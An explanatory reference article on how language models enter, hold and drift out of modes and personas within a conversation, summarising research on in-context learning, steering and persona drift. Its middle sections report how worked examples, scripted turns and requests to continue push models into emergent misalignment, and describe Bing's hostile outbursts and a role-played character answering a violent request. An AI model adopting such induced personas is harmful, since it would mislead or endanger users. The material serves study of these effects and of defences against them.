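# Mode switching in language models: how a mode starts, persists and ends within a conversation

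## What a mode is and what a model keeps between turns

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are networks that developers train to predict text. During a conversation, a model can adopt a way of answering, such as a style, a character, a task or a habit of refusing. Its later replies then tend to continue the pattern, even when the latest message alone would not have prompted it. This reference calls such a pattern a *mode*. The main open question about modes is whether a model carries something forward from one turn to the next or works out how to reply from scratch each time.

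In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B a short script in which a user announces that today is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In reply to two sample questions, the scripted assistant places all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica and agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun. The researchers then asked about matters the script never touches, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% without the script to 11.8% with it. Gemma continued in the same manner as the scripted assistant even though the researchers had written all of the assistant's lines.

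### Tokens, chats and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. The context is everything the model reads before its next reply.

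Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a chat model still continues a single sequence of tokens. Software turns the list of messages into that sequence and inserts markers that show who is speaking. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, some models continue the user's message instead. Besides the user's and assistant's messages, there is usually a system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. It normally comes before the conversation, and models give it special weight.

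Developers train these models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it written by or about people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting model to an author who must understand many characters to write their lines. Post-training then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers set by training) on dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely. This produces the default assistant persona, the character a chat model shows when it isn't asked for anything else. According to the paper, post-training selects and refines one character from a large repertoire, and the others can still appear in a conversation.

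At each token and each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers called its activations. One can treat such a list as a point $h$ in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction $v$. The projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activation lies along that direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play up to 275 characters, including a consultant and a ghost. They built one such direction by subtracting the average activation for the characters from the average for the default assistant.

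Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, without changing the text. When a system prompt cast Qwen 3 32B as a debugger, it still gave its name as Qwen. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering along a direction can therefore change the persona, so the link between the two can be more than a correlation.

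### What happens at each turn

When a user sends a message, the application adds it to the transcript and submits the whole transcript to the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls this arrangement stateless, and OpenAI likewise describes each request for text as independent of the others. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, but this changes only who keeps the transcript, and OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens as input. A developer can make up the assistant's earlier turns, as the opposite-day researchers did. The transcript can also hold text the user never sees, such as the model's earlier reasoning, which OpenAI lets developers pass back in encrypted form.

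The model then processes the tokens in order. For each one it computes arrays of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens, through a mechanism called attention. Repeating this for a long transcript at every turn takes a lot of computation, so providers cache the results. According to OpenAI's guide to caching, a later request can reuse the stored keys and values only if the beginning of the text matches exactly. If someone changes an early word, the system has to recompute everything after it. If the cache expires, the system recomputes the same numbers from the text, apart from rounding differences. The model then processes any new text and writes its reply by predicting one token at a time, without changing its weights.

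*LiveMem* (2026), a paper on models that run for very long periods, describes a model's output as $y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid C_t)$. With fixed weights $\theta$, the output $y_t$ depends only on $C_t$, the model's representation of the tokens now in its context window. Text that drops out of the window loses its influence unless some other system brings it back. A mode can therefore persist only in the text in the window and in the numbers the model computes from it.

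A later token cannot change what the model computed at an earlier one. When a user calls off opposite day, they add a sentence to the end of the transcript, but the original announcement and its keys and values remain unchanged.

### A test for a mode

The definition of a mode suggests a test. Hold the latest message $u$ fixed, swap one set of earlier turns $H$ for another set $H'$, and see whether the probability of some behaviour $b$ changes:

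$$P(b \mid H, u) \neq P(b \mid H', u)$$

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a strict version of this test on five models and six kinds of task, including coding, arithmetic and summarising. They started from finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They then replayed the user's messages word for word, replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They should not have changed if the earlier replies had been only a record.

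The placeholder also shortens the context, which might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers repeated the word in 264 of the conversations until the placeholder was as long as each original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, so length almost certainly doesn't explain it.

The effect is inconsistent, however. Li and colleagues next took 237 conversations that had scored lower than the same task given in one message, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the score, but 57.6% of all replacements made no difference. The 63.7% figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations because the researchers had picked cases with room to improve.

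A conversation can pass this test without a mode. If a user mentions that her train leaves from Leeds and later asks where it leaves from, the answer depends on the earlier turns only through recall. A mode is evident when earlier turns change the reply to a message they contain no relevant facts about, as with the question about sound in a vacuum. The scores that Li and colleagues report combine both effects, because an earlier reply can make later replies worse by stating a false assumption or by setting a habit.

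Later in a conversation, exact details are also harder to read from a model's activations than the conversation's general shape. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight models on dialogues in which a user gives requirements for a service, such as a restaurant search. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from activations. At the place where the user had stated an exact value, such as a name or a time, a probe recovered it with 96–99% accuracy. Three turns later, at the last position before the model acted, accuracy was 18–31%. Probes at that same position could still identify the active subject and the kinds of requirement that applied quite reliably.

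Dokme and Heck then blocked the models from attending to where the value appeared. Accuracy in producing the value fell from 47.3–60.5% to 20.2–23.9%, while the probes' readings of the conversation's structure barely changed. It seems that a stated fact largely stays where the user put it until the model looks it up, whereas the kind of conversation under way is available at the point of reply. A mode is plausibly available there too, but this is an extrapolation, because these dialogues involved no personas or styles.

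### Bing and the role-play view

Modes drew public attention in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, recounts an exchange in which the bot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after a user turned out to be a journalist. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week of testing, reported that the bot could become repetitive or stray from its intended tone in long sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected users' tone.

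In another post, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft soon announced limits of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, and told users to clear the context between sessions. The session limit later rose to 6 turns and then to 8, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. Clearing the context removes everything that a mode could persist in, so it was bound to work whatever caused the trouble, and its success does not reveal the cause.

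A few months later, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gave an influential account of such behaviour. It proposed treating a chatbot as a role-player. The opening instructions outline a character, and the conversation then adds to that outline or replaces it. Love triangles are common in fiction, so a conversation that begins to resemble one can lead the model to play the rejected lover.

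Shanahan and colleagues add that the model never settles on a single character, using the game of 20 questions as an illustration. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot picks no object at the start and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. On this view, a role works the same way. At any moment, a range of characters is compatible with the text so far, and each new exchange narrows that range. They note an exception: a model that writes the object down in a hidden monologue has fixed it, as long as the monologue stays in the context. This exception matters more now that many models reason before they answer.

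### Three readings

The role-play view is an early version of one of three interpretations of what a mode is. More than one of these interpretations could be correct, and a reply format might persist for a different reason than a persona does.

On the carried-state reading, the activations at some point in the conversation store a compact record of the mode, and later replies depend more on that record than on the text that produced it. If so, changing the record should change later replies even when the text stays the same, and blocking access to the original instruction should leave the mode largely intact. Some of the mode should also linger after the user cancels it.

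Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) favour a picture of this kind in *Old Habits Die Hard*. Across three model families, they found that where behaviour persisted from turn to turn, the models' internal representations also stayed close together, which they call a "geometric trap". The correlation is suggestive, but it doesn't distinguish between the three readings, because similar text produces similar activations on all of them.

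On the fresh-inference reading, the model estimates anew at each reply what sort of conversation the transcript records and what sort of speaker is answering. A mode should then strengthen with evidence for it and weaken with evidence against it, regardless of who wrote the earlier replies. Lampinen and colleagues found that scripts written by other models shifted Gemma's internal representations much as a conversation of its own did. This is weaker support than it looks, because the model builds the same keys and values for a borrowed script as for identical words of its own, along with any carried state. They found stronger evidence in a script where two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious. The representations swung back and forth with the speaker, which is hard to reconcile with a persistent state.

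Lu and colleagues report something similar for the Assistant Axis. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, and they conclude that the model's previous position mattered less. They point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far, so the result does not isolate the influence of earlier turns.

The simplest reading is that the model copies surface features of its earlier replies, such as their wording, layout or sequence of steps, without estimating what kind of conversation it is in. If so, paraphrasing those replies should break the mode, and the mode should not spread to tasks of a different form. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that models attend strongly to their own previous responses and imitate them as if they were worked examples. *Breaking Contextual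 Inertia* (2026) finds that a model's final answer usually resembles the reply before it, even when that reply was wrong. Two attempts at the same task would be somewhat similar anyway, but the repeated errors are harder to explain that way.

In opposite day, Gemma answered nearly nine in ten questions wrongly, which copying alone cannot explain. The true answers were balanced between yes and no, so a model that only repeated one of the two words would have been right about half the time. Gemma had to draw on the true answer and invert it.

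## How a conversation puts a model into a mode

The opposite-day script combined an instruction, worked examples and replies attributed to the model, any of which might start a mode. Researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed to learn what each contributes.

### Instructions, examples and earlier replies

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight pieces of bad advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports. They presented the same advice in different forms and then asked the model 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects such as philosophy or personal wishes. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each answer for coherence and for alignment (roughly, how safe and well-meant it was). The researchers counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 on alignment.

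When the researchers presented the advice to Gemini as document excerpts, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned. They then turned the advice into worked examples, each a question with its response, and left an open slot for the next response. The rate of misaligned answers rose by 30.0 percentage points for the investment advice and 31.6 for the sports advice, and it rose for all ten sets of advice they sampled in each domain.

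An instruction had an even larger effect. In a separate run with the investment advice, Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to continue the pattern, style and attitude of the preceding text, and the rate of misaligned answers after reading documents rose from 0% to 68.0%. With the same request and safe advice of matching length, the rate stayed at 0%. An instruction can also prevent a mode from starting. Two versions of the request had produced misaligned answers 40–56% of the time, but when a system prompt labelled the advice as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each test was misaligned.

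The researchers also placed the advice in the assistant's own earlier turns. With no request to continue, the rate stayed between 0% and 4.8%, so eight reckless replies barely affected what Gemini wrote on other subjects. This is surprising because worked examples had a 30-point effect, and a chat transcript is also a series of questions and answers. A plausible reason is that the model tends to complete a list that ends with an open slot, but to answer a new message from a user. The result covers only spread to unrelated subjects. Earlier replies have clearer effects on later replies of the same kind, including when the model repeats its own errors.

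Adding the request to continue raised the rate by about 45 points. Whether the advice came from the assistant's turns or from a software tool's output made little difference for Gemini but a large difference for xAI's Grok 4.1. With the request, Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after investment advice in the assistant's turns and 19.0% after sports advice, but less than 2% of the time when the same words came from a tool. Grok's sensitivity to the source fits the fresh-inference reading, because a model's estimate of how the assistant behaves should depend more on the assistant's replies than on a tool's output.

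The effect of the user's manner is harder to isolate. Microsoft reported that Bing sometimes reflected users' tone, but it based this on watching the product in use, not on an experiment. In the nearest measurement, Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message largely determined where the next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but their result doesn't separate what users asked from how they asked it. Personality mirroring is the closest thing to a mode that the user's manner alone might start.

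### Switches built in by training

Some modes have a dedicated control. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can either write out long reasoning before an answer or answer directly, and a user can choose between the two by adding a short flag to a message. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the model on examples of both kinds, with an empty reasoning block in the direct answers to keep the format the same. They also inserted several flags at random into longer dialogues and trained the model to follow the most recent one.

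A flag therefore sets a mode that lasts until the next flag. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 on its developers' test of switching within a conversation after this stage of training, and 98.9 after a further round of reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. Training can evidently give one short flag enough weight to override any number of earlier ones. A model that only counted the flags would fail this test, because it would keep thinking after a single request to stop if most of the earlier requests were to think.

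However, a model that follows the flag to turn thinking off may still reason in its answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens in thinking mode and got 63% right. In no-thinking mode it got 24% right but still wrote 4,062 tokens, or several pages. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the no-thinking mode of released models as a softened form of thinking.

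Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, looked for this in six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They turned off each model's built-in thinking or set it to the lowest level available, then had a judge model check whether the text before the final answer contained a step of reasoning. The judge found one in 5.15% of replies to yes/no questions, 45.57% to multiple-choice questions and 99.69% to open-ended questions. When the researchers also told the models to answer without any reasoning, the rates fell to 0.12%, 5.39% and 62.00%. Average accuracy on the open-ended questions also fell by about 15 points.

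The open-ended questions came from mathematics tests, so their subject, rather than their format, might have explained the pattern. Lei and colleagues therefore rewrote one set of mathematical questions in all three formats for Qwen3-32B. With thinking switched off, the model reasoned visibly in 36.90% of replies to the yes/no version, 86.95% for multiple choice and 90.14% for the open-ended version. The format of a question evidently affects whether the model reasons even when the switch is off. Adding the phrase "Think step by step" also often brought the reasoning back with the switch off, although GPT-5.4 still mostly gave bare answers to the yes/no and multiple-choice questions. These tests used single messages, so they measure how fully a switch sets a mode but not how long the mode lasts.

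Later training can cause thinking-mode behaviour to appear in no-thinking mode. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), this behaviour accounts for much of the gain in accuracy when developers apply reinforcement learning only in no-thinking mode.

### Inferring a concept from examples

A few examples can put a model into a mode that nobody planned, unlike a flag, which developers plan in advance. The standard account goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In-context learning means adapting to a task shown in the context without any change to the weights. Xie and colleagues argued that models acquire this ability because most documents are consistent from beginning to end. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict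 the next word in a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is.

They call the hidden kind a concept, $\theta$. Suppose a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". A model that has inferred the concept will continue with "Polish". Formally, its prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\;d\theta$$

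Each concept's weight in this average, $p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$, is its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to the concept's prior probability $p(\theta)$ times $p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)$, the probability of the prompt given that concept.

After $n$ examples, the likelihood of a rival concept $\theta$ divided by that of the concept $\theta^*$ that actually produced the examples is $e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}$, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-ratio per example. If that average settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and $\theta^*$ comes to dominate the prediction. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens if each example does more to distinguish $\theta^*$ from its rivals than the joins between examples do to obscure it. The joins obscure it because they are unusual in ordinary text. In a biography,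 for example, "German" is seldom followed by another person's name. Longer examples help because each one carries more evidence.

The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unobserved states. It also assumes that the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Xie and colleagues relaxed the second assumption by training small networks on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy increased with the number and length of the examples. The networks did not learn from examples at all if their training text contained only one concept, or if the examples came from a concept that was not in that text.

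If the account is right, that last failure implies that a conversation selects a mode the model already has rather than creating a new one. This agrees with Marks and colleagues' picture of a repertoire of characters. Opposite day fits this well enough, because it is a common children's game that the training text probably describes many times.

It is less certain that real language models behave like Bayesian learners, and at best they do so approximately. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have confirmed the Bayesian account as a good approximation in artificial settings, such as models that fit a line to points in the context. But a learner that treated examples as independent evidence would be unaffected by their order, and Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%. *AutoElicit*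 (2024) cites evidence that language models also violate the martingale property, which requires a learner's present forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property whenever the order of the data carries no information.

### A formula for the shift

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a formula that predicts when a model will adopt a persona. They tested five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 yes-or-no questions that asked the model whether it would say a particular statement. They put up to 128 examples before the test question, formatted as earlier chat turns in which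 the assistant always answered as the persona would. They ran most of the experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and repeated them on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

The formula compares two possibilities: that the persona $c$ is the right one for this context $x$, or that it is not ($c'$). Taking the logarithm of the odds turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

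The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, written $b$, and reflects how likely the persona is before any examples. The second is the evidence from the examples. If every example counted equally, $N$ examples would provide evidence proportional to $N$. Earlier work on many-example prompts, including the scaling laws for harmful examples, had instead found diminishing returns that follow a power law. If the $n$th example contributes $A n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the total is

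$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}A\,n^{-\alpha}\;\approx\;\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model while it read the examples. They built a direction for each persona much as Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis, by comparing answers that matched the persona with answers that did not, and added it with strength $m$. If the model represents the persona along a line in activation space, steering should change the log-odds by an amount proportional to $m$, whatever the context contains. This gives their full formula:

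$$\log o(c\mid x)=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $o(c\mid x)$ is the odds of the persona, and the researchers estimate $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ from the model's behaviour. The probability of an answer in character is $1/(1+e^{-\log o})$. It reaches one half when the log-odds are zero, which happens at

$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In this invented example, the prior odds of a persona are 1 to 1,000, so $b=-\ln 1000\approx-6.9$, and the evidence is the square root of $N$ ($\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$). The last column adds steering that contributes 2 to the log-odds.

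| Examples ($N$) | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 12 | −3.4 | 3% | 19% |
| 24 | −2.0 | 12% | 50% |
| 48 | 0.0 | 50% | 88% |
| 96 | 2.9 | 95% | 99% |

The first 12 examples add more to the log-odds than the next 12, yet they raise the probability by only about 3 percentage points. The next 12 raise it by 9 points, and the 24 after that by 38. The probability follows an S-shaped curve because a given change in log-odds changes the probability most when the two possibilities are about equally likely. Steering moves the curve's midpoint from 48 examples to about 24. A sudden change in a model's behaviour therefore doesn't prove that something inside it changed suddenly, since evidence that builds up smoothly produces the same effect.

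The measured curves had this S shape, and positive steering shifted them towards fewer examples and negative steering towards more. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the prior, since it adds the same amount regardless of the input. But under very strong steering, the models' answers fell back to chance, even after long runs of examples, and steering had no clear effect on one other small model, Phi-4-mini.

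The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to data from most steering strengths and predicting behaviour at the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged across the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The correlation between predicted and actual midpoints was 0.97 for Llama.

This test is less demanding than the figure of 0.98 suggests. The researchers fitted the four parameters separately for each model and persona, using data that included every number of examples. The test therefore shows that the formula can fill in behaviour at missing steering strengths, but not that it can predict the midpoint for a new persona, or behaviour after 128 examples from behaviour after 10. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sequences of examples, so any particular conversation might switch earlier or later.

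A good fit also doesn't settle whether a mode is a state the model carries through the conversation. The formula gives the total evidence at the point of reply, which a model could compute by consulting all the examples again each time or by keeping a running summary in its activations. Either way, the steering results imply that something close to the total must be present in the activations at a middle layer, where adding a direction can change it.

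### A broad persona or a narrow pattern

Bigelow and colleagues balanced their questions between "yes" and "no" answers, so the models could not have stayed in character by repeating one word. But all the statements in a set concern the same trait, so the models could have done so by following a narrow rule such as "agree with callous remarks". A better test of whether a model has inferred a whole persona is whether examples on one subject change its behaviour on others.

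Researchers first saw such an effect in fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They named this behavior emergent misalignment. The behavior largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Afonin and colleagues later reported that examples in the context can have a similar effect without any training.

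The experiments of Liu and colleagues independently test that claim. Some of their 64 questions touched on money or physical danger, where reckless answers might have directly continued the examples. The researchers removed all of these, along with questions about medicine, crime and people in distress. On the remaining 35, Gemini still gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after worked examples of bad investment advice, compared with 1.1% after the same advice in documents. For the sports advice, the rates were 31.4% and 1.4%. In reply to a question about loneliness after moving abroad, Gemini recommended that the user cut off their existing social support and adapt by "sink-or-swim". It is hard to see what pattern of wording Gemini could have copied from investment tips to produce that reply.

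Worked examples of bad investment advice raised the rate on only 21 of the 35 questions, and the effect varied greatly between models. Grok showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for investment advice, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several smaller open models showed no consistent effect even after 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Liu and colleagues add that ordinary instruction-following might explain part of their results, because a model that follows a request to continue bad behaviour will behave badly. This objection is weaker for the worked examples, which came with no such request.

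Fine-tuning studies give some support to the persona interpretation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, whereas training on instructions and responses made from the same content did. This parallels the difference between documents and worked examples in the context, where bad content also changed the model's behaviour mainly when it appeared as something an assistant had said.

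*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives causal evidence that a small set of persona-related directions, present in a model before any fine-tuning, can produce broad misalignment. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without that fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. If examples in a context act on the same directions, a few examples could have wide effects, but these experiments did not test whether they do.

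Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present evidence against the persona interpretation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The farther away a prompt was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's reply tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found that changing the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply replace the model's character with an evil one, since a complete replacement should affect near and distant prompts alike.

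However, when the researchers in the same study used prompts to elicit a malicious persona, they found no relationship between distance and malice. A persona set by instruction thus seems to be broader than fine-tuned misalignment. Worked examples could resemble either, and Liu and colleagues' results are mixed. When they removed the related questions, the average rate barely fell, as one would expect from a broad persona, but many individual questions showed no effect.

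### Where the Bayesian account is weak

The formula allows for only two possibilities, which the researchers choose in advance. In Gemini, the effect of bad investment advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, because the model increasingly refused to answer. The formula cannot produce this decline, because each example that fits the character raises the log-odds. A likely explanation is that a long run of harmful examples is also evidence of an attempt to manipulate the model, which favours a third possibility, a cautious assistant that declines to continue. A Bayesian model could include this possibility, but only if someone knew to add it, and nobody specifies the possibilities in an ordinary conversation.

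Yes/no answers are a further simplification. They let the researchers measure a persona directly by the probability of a single word, whereas a free-form reply can be partly in character, or in character for a paragraph and then not. Bigelow and colleagues also tried a task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the tone of financial news, and the formula still fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96. The fit was weaker for traits that the model was already likely to show, such as an interest in science, with a correlation of 0.87.

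The models in the main experiments were also small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, followed the formula equally well but adopted the personas after only a few examples. Stronger models do not always switch faster, however, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not respond to Liu and colleagues' worked examples at all. The formula could fit these models with a very low prior or a very small $\gamma$. But it cannot explain why they resist as long as researchers can only estimate those values after observing a model's behaviour.

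The examples in the persona experiments were all consistent with one another, but real conversations contain mixed evidence. The order of this evidence can matter more than the amount, as it does for a Qwen3 model trained to follow the last flag.

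## Drift away from the default assistant persona

Researchers use the term *persona drift* for two opposite changes. A model that a system prompt has assigned a character can slip back into answering as the default assistant. A model with no assigned character can also stop answering as the default assistant and begin to sound like someone else. The weakening of the system prompt over a long conversation could explain the first change but not the second, because it should only move models closer to the default assistant.

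### An assigned persona fades

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of fading. The researchers had two copies of Llama-2-70B-chat talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. For example, one might be told to reply only in French and the other to sound joyful. To test whether the first copy was still following its prompt at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and ran a language detector on the new answer. Across 200 conversations, the models followed their instructions significantly less well by the eighth round. They also began to follow their partner's instruction, which they could infer only from the partner's replies.

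The researchers suspected that the attention mechanism caused the drift. A model's attention weights over the preceding text add up to 1, and the researchers tracked the share $\pi$ that went to the system prompt in a smaller Llama model. This share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly, $\pi$ would have shrunk steadily with every new token.

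Li and colleagues then raised the share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k=0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The change kept the model closer to its instructions but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. This is only modest evidence that falling attention causes the fading, because extra attention would probably strengthen an instruction regardless of what had weakened it.

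Newer models with much larger context windows also lose their assigned personas. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on eight fictional characters such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. In half of them, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in the other half, the user made ordinary requests taken from real chats, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one, so only the history differed.

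The models' knowledge of the character, style of speech and consistency in staying in character all declined, and declined more when the user made ordinary requests. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens, and no conversation filled a model's context window, so length doesn't explain it. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers the same models gave with no character assigned. The researchers also found 41% fewer combinations of words that distinguished in-character answers from default ones by the end of the conversations. The models were evidently returning to the default assistant, since becoming generally incoherent would not have made their answers more like the default ones.

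The return to the default had benefits. At the start of a conversation, models playing a character followed general instructions less well than they did without one. They also answered more harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. As the interviews went on, the quality of their answers to general instructions rose to the default level. In the conversations about ordinary tasks, this quality rose and then fell, with or without a persona.

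Refusals of harmful requests also rose towards the default level. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused to answer it after 102 rounds of interview. When playing another character, it also came to refuse a harmless question about staging a massacre for a television show. Larger models kept their personas better, but even the largest lost some fidelity.

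The fresh-inference reading explains why ordinary requests speed up the fading, because someone who wants a shortbread recipe is more likely to be talking to an assistant than to a vampire. It explains the fading in the interviews less well, because the system prompt and dozens of earlier replies there are all evidence for the vampire, and the formula of Bigelow and colleagues implies that more examples should strengthen the persona. Perhaps each slightly weaker performance gives the model a weaker example to follow. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest instead that the growing text dilutes the persona description until the model falls back on its trained behavior. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because they never rewrote the model's earlier replies while keeping the length the same.

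### Reminding a model of its persona

Reminders slow the fading of a persona but do not stop it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.6 played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, a panel of four models rated how strongly the latest exchange showed each of 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

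The researchers varied what the reminder contained and when the student model received it. Some conversations had three reminders at fixed points, while in others a reminder came only when the symptom score had moved far enough from its starting value. The table gives the reduction in the rate of decline, measured from the point when reminders could first take effect.

| Content of the reminder | Fixed schedule | Only after drift |
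|---|---|---|
| Full persona description | 35% | 38% |
| Two sentences pointing back to the system prompt | 22% | 27% |
| New instruction about the symptoms that had drifted | not tested | 87% |

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no reliable overall advantage. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, since a typical conversation needed four repetitions of the full description or five of the short reminder. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. Another model wrote the tailored instructions after comparing the student's current and starting scores on each symptom. The 87% figure probably overstates how well the persona persisted, because the same 18 ratings guided the corrections and measured their success.

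Leins and colleagues showed each reminder to the student model for one reply and then removed it from the context. On the fixed schedules, the symptom score fell by about five points over intervals without a reminder and barely changed over intervals with one. The reply written with the reminder stayed in the transcript but did not sustain the persona. This is some evidence against the carried-state reading, under which a restored persona should last for a while. However, the intervals without a reminder include the start of the conversation, when scores were falling anyway.

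A falling symptom score also doesn't prove that the model was returning to the default assistant. The judges didn't rate how closely it resembled an assistant, and a real student might mention fewer problems after the first few minutes too.

### How the Assistant Axis works

A model with no assigned persona has no character description to check its replies against. Lu and colleagues therefore used the Assistant Axis to measure how far each reply lies from the default assistant in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

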